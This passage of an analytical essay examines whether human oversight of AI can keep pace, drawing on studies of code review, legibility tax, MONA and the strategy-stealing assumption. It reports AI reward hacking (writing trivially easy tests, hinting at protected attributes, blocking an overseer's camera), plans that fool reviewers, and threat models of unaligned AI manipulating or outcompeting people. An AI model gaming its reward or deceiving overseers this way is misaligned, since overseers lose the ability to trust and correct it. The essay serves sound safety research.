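|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
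| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many, but could not keep up with the increase in pull requests. If the company had required comments on 39 per cent of pull requests, and people had commented on no more than they did, total volume could have grown only about 1.7-fold.

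After adjusting for size, the researchers found that pull requests written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They note that the delay might have been longer if the company had not begun to approve some changes automatically.

Other explanations are possible. The AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways their size did not reflect. The decline in human review was a trend across one company, with no comparison group, and managers may have automated reviews because the tools had become good enough rather than because people were overwhelmed. Merged changes were no more likely to be reversed, which would make sense if many of the lost reviews were unnecessary. But reversals are a crude measure that misses faults nobody has found yet. The company also had unlimited AI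 budgets and a public target, so other firms might see smaller effects.

Research on open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, also suggests that people often skip reviews when AI helps to write the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review. When contributors who did not own the code used AI, their changes were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. These changes may have been simpler, so the reviewers were not necessarily careless. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. The paper's own study of one company found no increase in rounds, so the extra work may depend on the project.

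*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines later stages of the work, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It compares the change in output of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

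| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor A, the output of the next grows by a factor of

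(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the output of the one before, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with θ in place of 1 − h and A in place of s. They estimate that σ is only 0.25, which makes the bottleneck tighter. With θ at 95 per cent, even an unlimited supply of code would increase the next stage's output only 2.7-fold, compared with 20-fold under Amdahl's law. But this calculation holds human effort at the later stages fixed. Programmers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, so the real limit should be higher.

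Slow review is only one possible cause of the pattern. The biggest drop is between lines of code and files, and AI may write longer code than people do. Counting releases also misses any increase in how much each release contains. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. They suggest that the extra apps may be poor, or that users may take time to discover them, a delay that faster review would not shorten.

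All of this evidence comes from a field in which mistakes are often easy to fix. A company can skip some reviews because it can reverse a bad change to its program. Overseers of exotic projects would have less excuse for skipping a check, because nobody can reverse a mistake such as the destruction of a brain. They would also often need much longer to find out whether they had made the right decision.

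### Ways to shorten the wait

People could approve general policies instead of individual operations. If each review takes an hour, reviewing 10,000 similar operations takes 10,000 hours. If writing a policy takes 100 hours and 1 per cent of the operations still need individual review, the total is 200 hours. For software, He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

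A policy on exotic transformations would need careful wording, because many permitted steps can add up to a forbidden change. A rule that let surgeons replace 1 per cent of a patient's brain cells per operation would let them replace most of her brain in an afternoon by operating a hundred times. The policy would also have to limit the total amount of change and its speed. An AI that searches for the most effective plan will tend to find any gap in the wording.

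Sampling saves more time, and Catalini and colleagues consider it inevitable once machines produce too much for people to check. If 1 per cent of plans are exotic, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, whether there are ten thousand plans or ten million. But if 100 of 10,000 plans are exotic and reviewers check a random 5 per cent, about 95 exotic plans will still go ahead. Sampling is therefore useful for measuring how often an automatic filter makes mistakes, but it is a poor way to prevent changes that nobody can undo.

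AI can also help people review by gathering the evidence and pointing out the difficult parts. If this cut five weeks of judgement to one, as it might, the project in the earlier example would run about 51 times faster instead of 17. Christiano and colleagues suggest having two AIs debate which future person to trust, each supporting its predictions with answers obtained through ELK. This would work only if ELK were solved.

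An AI that checks another AI's plans may share its blind spots. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of exotic plans, only 1 per cent get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10 per cent do when their mistakes are identical, and the second reviewer then adds only false confidence. Catalini and colleagues warn that checking could in that case seem to keep pace while the AI drifted further from what people want. The company that He and colleagues studied relied heavily on AI reviewers without a sudden fall in quality, which is mildly encouraging, but the company's measures would probably have missed subtle shared errors.

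Acting on predictions of what people would decide, as ARC's scheme does, would save the most time. If an AI could predict 99 per cent of the verdicts and people decided only the rest, the speed-up in the example would rise from about 17 times to about 95 times. The people who judge a possible future must not be the ones living in it. Otherwise, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the AI could win their approval by making them easy to please.

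Predictions of what people would decide should work best for ordinary plans, because people have judged many similar ones. They would be least reliable for exotic plans, which have few precedents and which people might judge differently after learning more. If a question has no right answer, some people would want to make the choice themselves even if an AI could predict it accurately. An AI could use predictions to carry out harmless, reversible plans at once and to prepare the others, so that work could begin as soon as people agreed.

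### Could people themselves become faster?

Some ordinary measures would increase people's capacity. Catalini and colleagues recommend better monitoring to reveal mistakes sooner, tools that let each expert check more, and simulated practice to replace the experience that junior staff lose. Training more reviewers would also shorten queues. But extra reviewers cannot shorten the wait when people have to see how something turns out, such as whether a patient is well ten years after brain surgery.

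An uploaded reviewer who ran 1,000 times faster than a brain could do five weeks of thinking in about 50 minutes, but the restriction would probably block uploading, along with any enhancement that rebuilt much of a reviewer's brain at once. Smaller improvements, such as a drug that helped a reviewer concentrate, would be allowed but would save far less time. Ordinary people, thinking at their usual speed, would have to decide whether to make an exception for uploaded reviewers.

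## How much capability is lost when people must be able to judge the work?

Human review could make AI less capable even if it took no time, because an AI limited to plans people can judge has fewer to choose from and may have to give up the best ones. How much capability it loses depends on exactly what people have to judge.

### Understanding a plan, evaluating it or judging its result

An engineer might approve an AI's bridge design in one of three ways, each restricting the AI less than the one before. She might approve it because she understands why every beam is where it is. She might instead run a long series of checks with the help of other software and approve the design because it passes, even though she doesn't understand it as a whole. Or she might ignore the design and look only at whether the bridge, if built, would stand for a century without anyone getting hurt.

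The distinction between understanding and evaluating comes from the comments on Paul Christiano's 2019 AI Alignment Forum post *The strategy-stealing assumption*. A commenter called riceissa defined a course of action as understandable if a person can follow the reasons for it without AI assistants, and as evaluable if she can assess those reasons through some procedure that uses AI assistants. riceissa credited another commenter, Wei Dai, with raising the distinction. Wei Dai then drew the distinction differently, so that AI can help with both, for example by giving video lectures, and what matters is whether the person ends up understanding the reasons herself or only has a score.

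Wei Dai also pointed out that an AI limited to actions people can understand could not match a superhuman strategy, and guessed that Christiano was therefore relying on evaluation. Christiano replied that he did not use the two terms that way, and that the essays behind the guess described different designs. The distinction therefore comes from the commenters and should not be attributed to ARC.

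In ARC's SmartVault, people judge only the results. Strictly speaking, the restriction requires only that, because it forbids certain states of the world but lets the AI choose how to reach any other.

Overseers could easily end up making the stricter demands. If nobody has solved ELK, a predicted result that looks good may be a fake, so a careful overseer will want to inspect the plan too. Some questions also depend on history. To know whether a chair is the same one, she has to know whether anyone swapped it, although she doesn't have to know how the machinery works. And when an AI proposes to build something entirely new, people may have to understand a good deal about it before they can tell whether their questions about it would still have answers. The restriction could therefore sacrifice little capability if people can trust an AI's answers about results, and a great deal if they can't.

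### Why explaining could cost more than learning

Christiano and colleagues give a reason to think that understanding could come to require more resources than people have. They consider a proposal in which AI assistants teach people whatever the SmartVault's AI knows. People would learn it by "doing science", which they use broadly to include reading books and weighing arguments as well as running experiments. The AI learned it by gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. These adjustments don't correspond to the steps people take when they learn, so there is no reason to expect both processes to need the same resources to reach the same knowledge, and either could need fewer for a given kind of knowledge.

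In protein folding, for example, a model that can also explain the folding might cost far more to train than one that only predicts the shapes of proteins. People might therefore come to rely on models that only predict, knowing nothing about them except that their predictions were good.

The extra computation matters because a competitive solution can use only a little more than training the AI without safeguards. If training takes 100 units of computation, a competitive solution can add 10, and a full explanation of what the AI has learned would take 900, people would have to stop long before they understood everything. The AI could then exploit something they hadn't learned. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses an unfamiliar fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. People who had learned a great deal, but not that fact,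 would still approve the plan.

They also give a reason for hope: a finished model may be much easier to understand than to discover. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules alone, but with the running program, people might match its parts to familiar things in a few years. It is hard to say how people would recognise the right match, especially if the model contained nothing that corresponded to their concepts.

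Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they only need to describe a case that could happen. A proof that people can always learn what gradient descent learns, with little extra effort, would refute their argument, but finding one field where explanations are easy to produce would not.

The practical worry, that explaining models will take disproportionately more computation as they grow, is easier to test. Researchers could compare the extra computation needed to explain a model to people with the computation needed to train it. If the extra computation stayed at 5 per cent of the training computation for proteins, computer chips and financial markets while models grew a thousandfold, the worry would be mistaken for those fields. If it rose from 5 per cent to 50 and then to 500, the worry would be right. The explanations would also have to be good enough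 to use, since people often feel they understand something when they don't. Researchers could check this by asking people to predict what the model would do in new situations, including some where it had been deliberately taught a trick.

### The legibility tax

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model to solve grade-school maths problems by writing out its steps and then giving an answer. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right. They were reliable on solutions from before the training, but slower and less accurate on those from after it. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model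 often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model together with a smaller one, the verifier, which had to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In some attempts they rewarded the large model for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in others for incorrect solutions that did. After each round, they trained a new verifier on the misleading solutions from earlier rounds. By the end, contractors could judge the model's honest solutions as accurately as its solutions from before this training, and more of the honest solutions were correct.

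The legible model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. According to OpenAI, where they did the work, the method achieved half the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. As a hypothetical example, if training for correctness alone raised accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent, the legible model would reach 75 per cent.

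The size of the verifier also mattered. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power, but at a ten-thousandth the training became unstable and produced weak, illegible solutions. A verifier as large as the model didn't help either, perhaps because the model could then predict the verifier's mistakes. Better settings might have fixed these failures, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check a much stronger model. If so, people could be too weak as well.

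The unavoidable loss is probably less than half. Kirchner and colleagues say they may have limited accuracy by requiring the model's own working to be legible. The model could instead work without that constraint, and a second model could then explain the work to people. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) takes this approach. A solver produces rough working, and a translator turns it into a clear proof with the same reasoning and answer. A "sneaky" translator tests the verifier by writing equally clear solutions that lead to wrong answers.

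The honest translator has to keep the solver's answer, so explaining it should not make it less accurate. But this may only move some of the loss elsewhere. The verifier might reject a correct answer because the translator could not explain it, or the explanation might be neat but have little to do with how the solver found the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a model's reasoning can look coherent at each step yet skip something that only a strong model could fill in. It also notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some ask whether a weak checker can catch bad answers, and others ask whether a person can follow the text, so their measurements of the legibility tax are hard to compare.

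*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) also found a substantial loss. It compared a model that only had to give answers to 120 tasks with versions that had to supply something checkable, a program that produced the answer. With its largest budget, about 17 model calls per task, the answer-only method solved 93 tasks, while the method that had to supply a program solved 68, or 27 per cent fewer. Writing programs also took more computation. With a single attempt at each answer, the answer-only method needed 1.39 calls per task, while two methods that wrote programs needed 5.16 and 9.9 to reach about the same score.

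Asking for a program in different ways recovered some of the lost tasks. Together, fourteen ways of asking solved 81 tasks, including nine that the answer-only method had failed. But the answer-only method solved 93, including 21 that none of the fourteen solved. These results apply to one model and the methods the researchers tried, so a better method might reduce the gap further.

### Approving each step in advance

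*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies a stricter kind of oversight, in which an AI learns to take only steps that an overseer expects to be useful. The goal is to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. An AI that plans many steps ahead can use an early step to set up a trick that earns reward later, and the overseer may never notice.

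In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's opinion:

reward now + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later, made without seeing the outcome. The AI can still take actions that help in the long run, but only when the overseer can see why they would. It gains nothing by preparing a trick for a later step. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks.

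| Task | What ordinary training taught the AI | What happened with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write correct but very easy tests | Lower scores in training, but better programs |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | To hint at the nationality through the tone of the summary | About the best score possible without using nationality |
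| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera with a box and push both boxes in | The AI did not learn to block the camera |

In the loan task, the researchers invented data in which the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time, so an AI that cheated could score much higher. MONA removed that advantage, which nobody should want. In the programming task, MONA improved the real result, as measured by tests the AI had not written.

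These results do not show that requiring approval leaves capability intact. Farquhar and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt an AI into cheating, and none of them rewarded a brilliant plan that the overseer would fail to appreciate. They expect an AI trained with MONA to miss such plans. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Go has a perfect measure of success, but where the measure is imperfect, a baffling move might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in the measure, and people may be unable to tell which. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because the dangers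 it would prevent were still limited.

The overseer's opinion does not have to be very accurate. When the researchers added random errors to it in the box task, they could still get good behaviour by letting the AI plan slightly further ahead, but when the AI planned too far ahead, it learned to block the camera again.

But the approval must not depend on what actually happens. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the decision-maker finished each case, and the researchers based approval on how well its decision turned out. The AI went back to hinting at the applicant's nationality. Judging only results would therefore reward an AI for fooling its overseers, unless they had a reliable reporter. If they had one, they could let the AI make a move like Move 37 whenever the predicted outcome passed their questions. Otherwise, they might have to approve individual steps and accept the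 loss of capability.

### Does playing like a human make an AI weaker?

Games offer a way to measure what an AI loses by staying close to familiar human behaviour. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022), Jacob, Wu and colleagues combined a model that imitates human players with a search for better moves. In its simplest form, their approach makes the probability of choosing a move a proportional to

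h(a) × exp(q(a)/λ)

Here h(a) is the probability that a person would play move a, q(a) is the search's estimate of the move's value, and λ sets how strongly the AI prefers human moves. The AI copies people when λ is very large and plays whichever move has the highest estimated value when λ is very small. Suppose people would play one move half the time and another once in 10,000 times. The AI can still favour the rare move, but only if its estimated value is higher by at least 8.5λ, because the common move is 5,000 times as likely and exp(8.5) is about 5,000.

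In chess and Go, adding some search to imitation produced stronger play than imitation alone and predicted people's moves more accurately. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages between players, this method predicted moves as well as imitation did and played substantially better. People search for good moves too, so adding some search can make an AI both stronger and more human-like.

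These comparisons are with an AI that only copies people, so they don't show that a human-like AI can match the strongest unrestricted one. Diplomacy may also favour human-like play, because a player needs allies who can guess what she will do. A move that a person might well have played can still be part of a plan that nobody understands.

### Teaching people what the AI has learned

People can also reduce the loss by learning from the AI. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its internal activity for patterns that might represent chess concepts. They kept the ones that seemed to go beyond human games and that another AI could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these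 concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, all four did better on new ones.

This is direct evidence that gradient descent finds some knowledge that is new to the best human experts but that they can still learn. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice. More importantly for the restriction, Schut and colleagues deliberately discarded concepts that another AI could not learn, so we can learn little from the experiment about how much of AlphaZero's strength people could acquire. Grandmasters remain far weaker than the best chess programs, which suggests that they cannot acquire most of that strength, at least at the speed people play.

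AI systems can write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician still has to make sure that the theorem in Lean is the one she cares about, but she can then evaluate the result, in Wei Dai's terms, without understanding the reasons for it. The check works however strange the proof is, so it rules out very few good ideas. Results without a formal proof still need someone who can follow the argument.

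Software and chip design could use similar checks where engineers can write down exactly what a product must do. But nobody has a formal definition of being alive or of being the same person, and a proof about a computer model of a brain applies to the real brain only as far as the model is accurate. Formal proof could therefore make much of the AI's engineering trustworthy, but people would still have to judge the questions that the restriction protects.

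### When a person makes the AI's answer worse

People who check an AI's work can also reject good work. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was. It also tended to hurt on tasks that involved making a decision, but results were better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

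Simple arithmetic shows why a strong AI is hard to improve on. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time. A person wrongly overrules it in a share x of the cases where it is right, and corrects it in a share y of those where it is wrong. Together they are right in a share

0.9 × (1 − x) + 0.1 × y

of cases. This is better than the AI alone only if y is more than nine times x. If she wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its right answers and corrects 30 per cent of its wrong ones, the pair is right 88.5 per cent of the time. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, y has to be more than 99 times x. She would then make the results worse by overruling just over 1 per cent of its right answers, even if she caught every mistake.

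The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, when AI systems were much weaker, so people may now be the weaker partner in more tasks. But average accuracy is the wrong measure for irreversible decisions. If approving an exotic plan by mistake did a thousand times as much harm as rejecting a good one, an overseer who lowered average accuracy could still be well worth having. She would also do less damage if she could only block a plan and the AI chose the replacement.

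### Are the best plans exotic?

These experiments measure how much capability is lost when work must be legible or humans must approve it. The restriction doesn't always require either, so none of them measures the loss from the restriction itself. Solving a school maths problem can't make it unclear who is alive, so a ban on exotic outcomes would not have reduced capability in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, however large the legibility tax was. A direct test would give the same AI the same goals twice, once with exotic outcomes forbidden, and compare the best plans it found.

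The loss would depend more on which plans the rule blocked than on how many. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 plans whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best will be worth about 0.999 on average. If the rule blocks 900 plans at random, the best of the remaining 100 will still be worth about 0.990, a loss of less than 1 per cent. If it blocks only the best 100, the loss is about 10 per cent.

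The loss is much greater if a few plans are far better than the rest, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect of the best uses of matter and energy. If the value of the best plan grows with the square root of the number of plans considered, blocking 90 per cent of them at random removes about two-thirds of the value, and blocking the best ones would remove more.

For furniture, power stations and most drugs, many designs can do nearly the same job, so the AI could probably find an ordinary plan almost as good as the one it had to give up. Digital minds are a harder case, because running a mind on a computer would make it fast and easy to copy but also makes the result exotic.

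## Can restricted AI keep pace with unrestricted rivals?

Giving up the best plans matters more when a rival can use them. A safe AI with a slightly worse way of generating power still generates plenty. But an unrestricted rival that uses the better way year after year and reinvests its gains could end up controlling most of the world.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Suppose people with aligned AI control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. In his 2019 post on the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano hopes to conclude that people will end up with about 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future. This follows if, for every strategy the unaligned AI could use, a group of people with similar resources has one that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. For example, if the unaligned AI could get rich by designing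 better batteries, an aligned AI could do the same and put the money in its owners' bank account.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In many two-player games, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no guaranteed way to win, because if one existed, the first player could make a harmless move and then use it. The proof doesn't require the first player to watch the opponent and copy his moves. Similarly, in Christiano's version, an aligned AI should find strategies as good as an unaligned AI's because it would search by the same methods, without spying on it.

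A commenter objected that a slow gunfighter gains nothing by learning that his opponent's strategy was to shoot first. Another replied that the assumption only requires an equally good strategy to exist at the start, when either man could still shoot first. That reading is fair, but people could strike first only if they knew the rival existed and were willing to attack it before it had done anything.

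Christiano thinks the assumption is strictly false but close enough to the truth to plan by. He argues that the long-run future depends mainly on whose preferences have influence, because decisions made now can change the timing of space settlement by only a few decades. Most ways of gathering resources work equally well whatever the resources are for. A majority can also use a minority's strategies, though often not the other way round. If the owners of 1 per cent of the world trade only with those who share their values, the other 99 per cent can do the same, with more partners. He accepts exceptions, such as a parliament with obscure rules that happen to favour one set of values.

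### Taylor's symmetry argument

Christiano's reasoning builds on a result Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a prize among the players in shares that add up to 1. The shares can also depend on an unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if two players who swap actions also swap shares, so nobody has an advantage because of who they are.

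Taylor proved that if a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, it can expect to win at least (k − 1)/k of the prize. The coalition needs to know the other side's policy, but not the unknown fact.

Suppose there are k = 100 players, one of them an unaligned AI that mines asteroids with a probability of 70 per cent and builds solar panels with a probability of 30 per cent. Each of the other 99 players independently chooses at random with the same probabilities. All 100 are then in the same position, so each can expect a hundredth of the prize, and the 99 together can expect 99 per cent. They don't need to know whether the asteroids contain metal, because the AI is taking the same gamble.

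If the unaligned side had two members who planned together, the other 98 players would form 49 pairs and do the same. The proof therefore never requires more secrecy or teamwork from the majority than the minority has. This matters because a large coalition is easier to spy on than a small one and may be unable to keep a plan secret.

The theorem guarantees a majority only a proportional share, though in some games a majority could take nearly everything. Suppose the prize goes to whoever picks the most popular of 1,000 actions. If the majority chooses an action at random and all its members take it, an outsider has only a one-in-1,000 chance of matching them. But a commenter on *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* pointed out that in other games, a coalition of nearly two-thirds of the players can't get more than half.

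Taylor also warned that, in the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on where one is. A rival beside a river might build a dam, but that plan would be useless in a desert. People need to copy how the rival turns its circumstances into a plan, and she says it is not obvious how they could work that out from its policy.

She does not discuss the restriction, but it breaks the symmetry her proof depends on. If the rival's best action is exotic, the other 99 players cannot take it. Suppose this action wins twice as much as any ordinary one. In a single round, the rival gets 2 parts in 101, or about 2 per cent of the prize, which hardly matters. But if everyone reinvests their winnings, the rival doubles in size relative to each of the others every round. After seven rounds, it is bigger than the other 99 combined.

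### How ARC's plan relies on the assumption

Under ARC's plan, the AI keeps people safe and gains flexible influence, and people decide how to use that influence. Christiano and colleagues list the assumptions this plan requires, which they note are essentially the strategy-stealing assumption. These include that people can be kept safe while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence, and that meeting people's basic needs does not interfere with those plans.

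The plan only needs an aligned AI to be as good at shaping the distant future as rivals that are trying to do so. If no AI can do it, people lose nothing when theirs can't either. Christiano and colleagues expect the aligned AI to use much of the same reasoning as its rivals. An unaligned AI that gathers resources for later copies of itself has to predict how those copies will gather resources for still later ones, and an aligned AI has to predict a similar chain of people, each choosing whom to trust next. The aligned AI's only extra task is to understand what people mean by being safe and how they want to change.

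Christiano and colleagues expect good results if the aligned AI is as smart as its rivals, reasonably competent at reasoning about people, and honest about the futures it predicts. An AI under the restriction could meet all three conditions and still fall behind, because it may have to reject plans that its rivals can use. They want people who take a conservative approach to stay competitive "rather than being relegated to irrelevance". The restriction is more conservative than anything they propose, which makes it harder to assume that the three conditions are enough.

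How much growth a restricted AI gives up depends on the version of the restriction. The local version still lets it build exotic things far from people, while under the global version it gives up whatever growth those things would bring.

### Does the cost compound?

Suppose unrestricted rivals start with 1 per cent of all resources and double them every year, while the restricted side starts with 99 per cent and grows more slowly. If d is the difference between the two sides' growth rates, in doublings per year, the rivals draw level after

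t = log₂(99) / d ≈ 6.63 / d years

If the restricted side's growth rate is 10 per cent lower, its resources double 0.9 times a year, so d is 0.1 and the rivals catch up after about 66 years. If its growth rate is 50 per cent lower, they catch up after about 13 years. The table shows the rivals' share of all resources at different times.

| Restricted side's growth rate | Rivals' share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 100 years | Rivals draw level after |
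|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% lower | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 663 years |
| 10% lower | 2.0% | 3.9% | 14% | 91% | 66 years |
| 50% lower | 24% | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 13 years |

A one-time loss does much less damage. If the restricted side loses half its resources at the start but then grows as fast as its rivals, it has 49.5 units to their 1 and keeps about 98 per cent of the total for ever. Even if it loses nine-tenths, it keeps 91 per cent. The restriction's effect therefore depends mainly on whether the losses it causes compound.

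A bigger lead at the start helps surprisingly little against a cost that compounds. If the restricted side begins with 99.9 per cent instead of 99, its rivals start out ten times smaller. Yet this only delays the point at which they draw level from 66 years to about 100 in one case, and from 13 years to 20 in the other.

Waiting for human judgement can cause a one-time loss or permanently slow growth. If people spend one year deciding on a policy and then grow at full speed, their rivals double once in the meantime, which is no worse than losing half of everything once. But if every doubling needs a new five-week round of decisions, the restricted side doubles every 57 weeks instead of every 52, and its rivals draw level after about 76 years. If better technology later allowed the rivals to double every five weeks, the same five-week review would halve the restricted side's growth rate. Starting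 again from 99 per cent, it would lose its lead in about 15 months.

These calculations assume steady growth, which can't continue for ever. The rivals would have to grow by a factor of about 10^20 to draw level in 66 years, and they might run out of materials or energy long before then. If all growth stopped after 40 years, their share would be only 14 per cent. When the restricted side grows half as fast as its rivals, however, they need to grow only about 10,000-fold to catch up, so physical limits are less likely to stop them. The model also leaves out trade, theft and war.

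The local version could replace a compounding loss with a one-time loss. Suppose people set aside half their resources for the places where they live, apply the rule there, and let AI use the other half without it. Even if the protected half never grows, the other half grows as fast as the rivals' resources, and people end up with at least 98 per cent of all resources. The global version doesn't allow this because it restricts all resources. But the arrangement works only if people can leave the remote AI alone. If it has to ask them before building each new factory, in case the factory threatens them, the delays will compound under the local version too.

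The same distinction applies to one of Christiano's own worries. If an unaligned AI spends everything on future influence while people spend only a tenth of their resources on it, he would not be surprised if the AI ended up with 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1. He calls this a one-time advantage, which is right if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and reinvest everything it earns. If they reinvest only a tenth of their income each year, their wealth grows 90 per cent more slowly, and the AI catches up in a little over seven years. Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value.

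### Bodies and minds as weak points

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people fail to align AI at all, which would leave them without powerful AI of their own to help them compete. He does not discuss the restriction, but it would make several of the other failures worse.

One disadvantage for an AI that protects people is that human bodies are fragile. An AI that cares only about making paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague, which wouldn't harm the AI itself, or to ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. Christiano replies that such an AI may be vulnerable too, because it depends on complicated infrastructure that people could attack. As a last resort, he suggests, an aligned AI could put people into cold storage and revive them when the danger had passed. He thinks this would work, though most people would hate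 it, and that it will almost certainly not be necessary.

The restriction might forbid even this last resort, because reviving frozen people could take enough brain repair to count as exotic. The local version has the same problem, because the repair would be to people themselves. An AI could still move people into sealed habitats, but it would have to keep them alive there for as long as the danger lasted.

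Human minds are another weak point. If an AI serves "whatever Paul wants", an enemy can gain as much by changing what Paul wants as by killing him. People could protect themselves by talking to one another only under tightly controlled conditions. Christiano thinks they might accept physical isolation from danger but would find it much harder to give up contact with others.

Some ideas may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagines a world where people are easier to convert to a simple creed, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to subtler values. Followers of the simple creed can then win by persuasion, and their opponents can't copy the strategy. He respects some changes of mind that come from argument. But if someone ran a brute-force search for an argument that converted people to such a creed, he would not conclude that the result was probably fine.

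The restriction would need public support for as long as it lasted, and a rival could easily find sympathetic cases against it, such as a dying child whose parents want to upload her. An argument from such a case might even be good, so people couldn't protect the restriction by ignoring all criticism. The restriction itself also wouldn't forbid a rival from manipulating the public.

### Recklessness, threats and coordination

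A reckless AI can use productive but dangerous methods that a cautious one has to avoid. Christiano doesn't think this matters much. In his view, it is far easier to cause human extinction deliberately than by accident, so people should worry more about deliberate attacks, even though fewer people want to make them. He adds that this depends on technology and could change. His reply doesn't address speed, however. A rival that skips human review grows faster even if the risks it takes never cause harm, and a restricted AI gives up that speed.

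Threats are harder to answer. A group with 1 per cent of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. The holders of the other 99 per cent can't make the same threat, because they want the world to survive. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case, since the shares of the prize in her game always add up to 1 and nobody can destroy it. Christiano is unsure how serious the problem is, but he can imagine it being a big one.

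Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might get the most resources by running huge numbers of digital processes that suffer, or might choose such a strategy because decent people wouldn't copy it. Christiano said it wasn't clear to him that this was possible. Of the failures they discussed, this is the closest to what the restriction could cause. Suppose the cheapest workers are digital minds, and nobody can tell whether they are people. Rivals could run billions of them, but the global version of the restriction would forbid the restricted side from running any. The local version might allow them on a distant asteroid, unless the overseers decided that they were people, whom it protects.

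AIs may also find it easier to work together. If their goals can be written down exactly, several AIs can agree on a compromise between those goals and then act as one. People who don't yet know what they want can't do this, so they have to rely on companies, governments and contracts to manage what they own jointly. If an efficient coalition of AIs held 1 per cent of the world, people might be unable to organise the other 99 per cent into 99 coalitions that work as well. Christiano replies that the damage is limited by how much a coalition gains from being large and by how well people can govern joint projects. He thinks existing ways of governing them are good enough.

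The restriction also requires people to agree on what counts as exotic. Companies that interpret the rule loosely will grow faster than those that interpret it strictly. By the earlier arithmetic, a company that starts with 1 per cent and quietly ignores the rule threatens the others' position as much as an unaligned AI of the same size.

One reviewer of Christiano's post said it had persuaded them that the assumption is mostly false. Part of their disagreement with Christiano is about what the assumption is for. Christiano mainly uses it to set a target for alignment research, which is to build AI that can use any strategy an unaligned AI could. That target can be sensible even if people who reached it would still lose for other reasons. Someone deciding whether to adopt the restriction needs to predict whether people would lose, so the exceptions Christiano lists matter much more to them.

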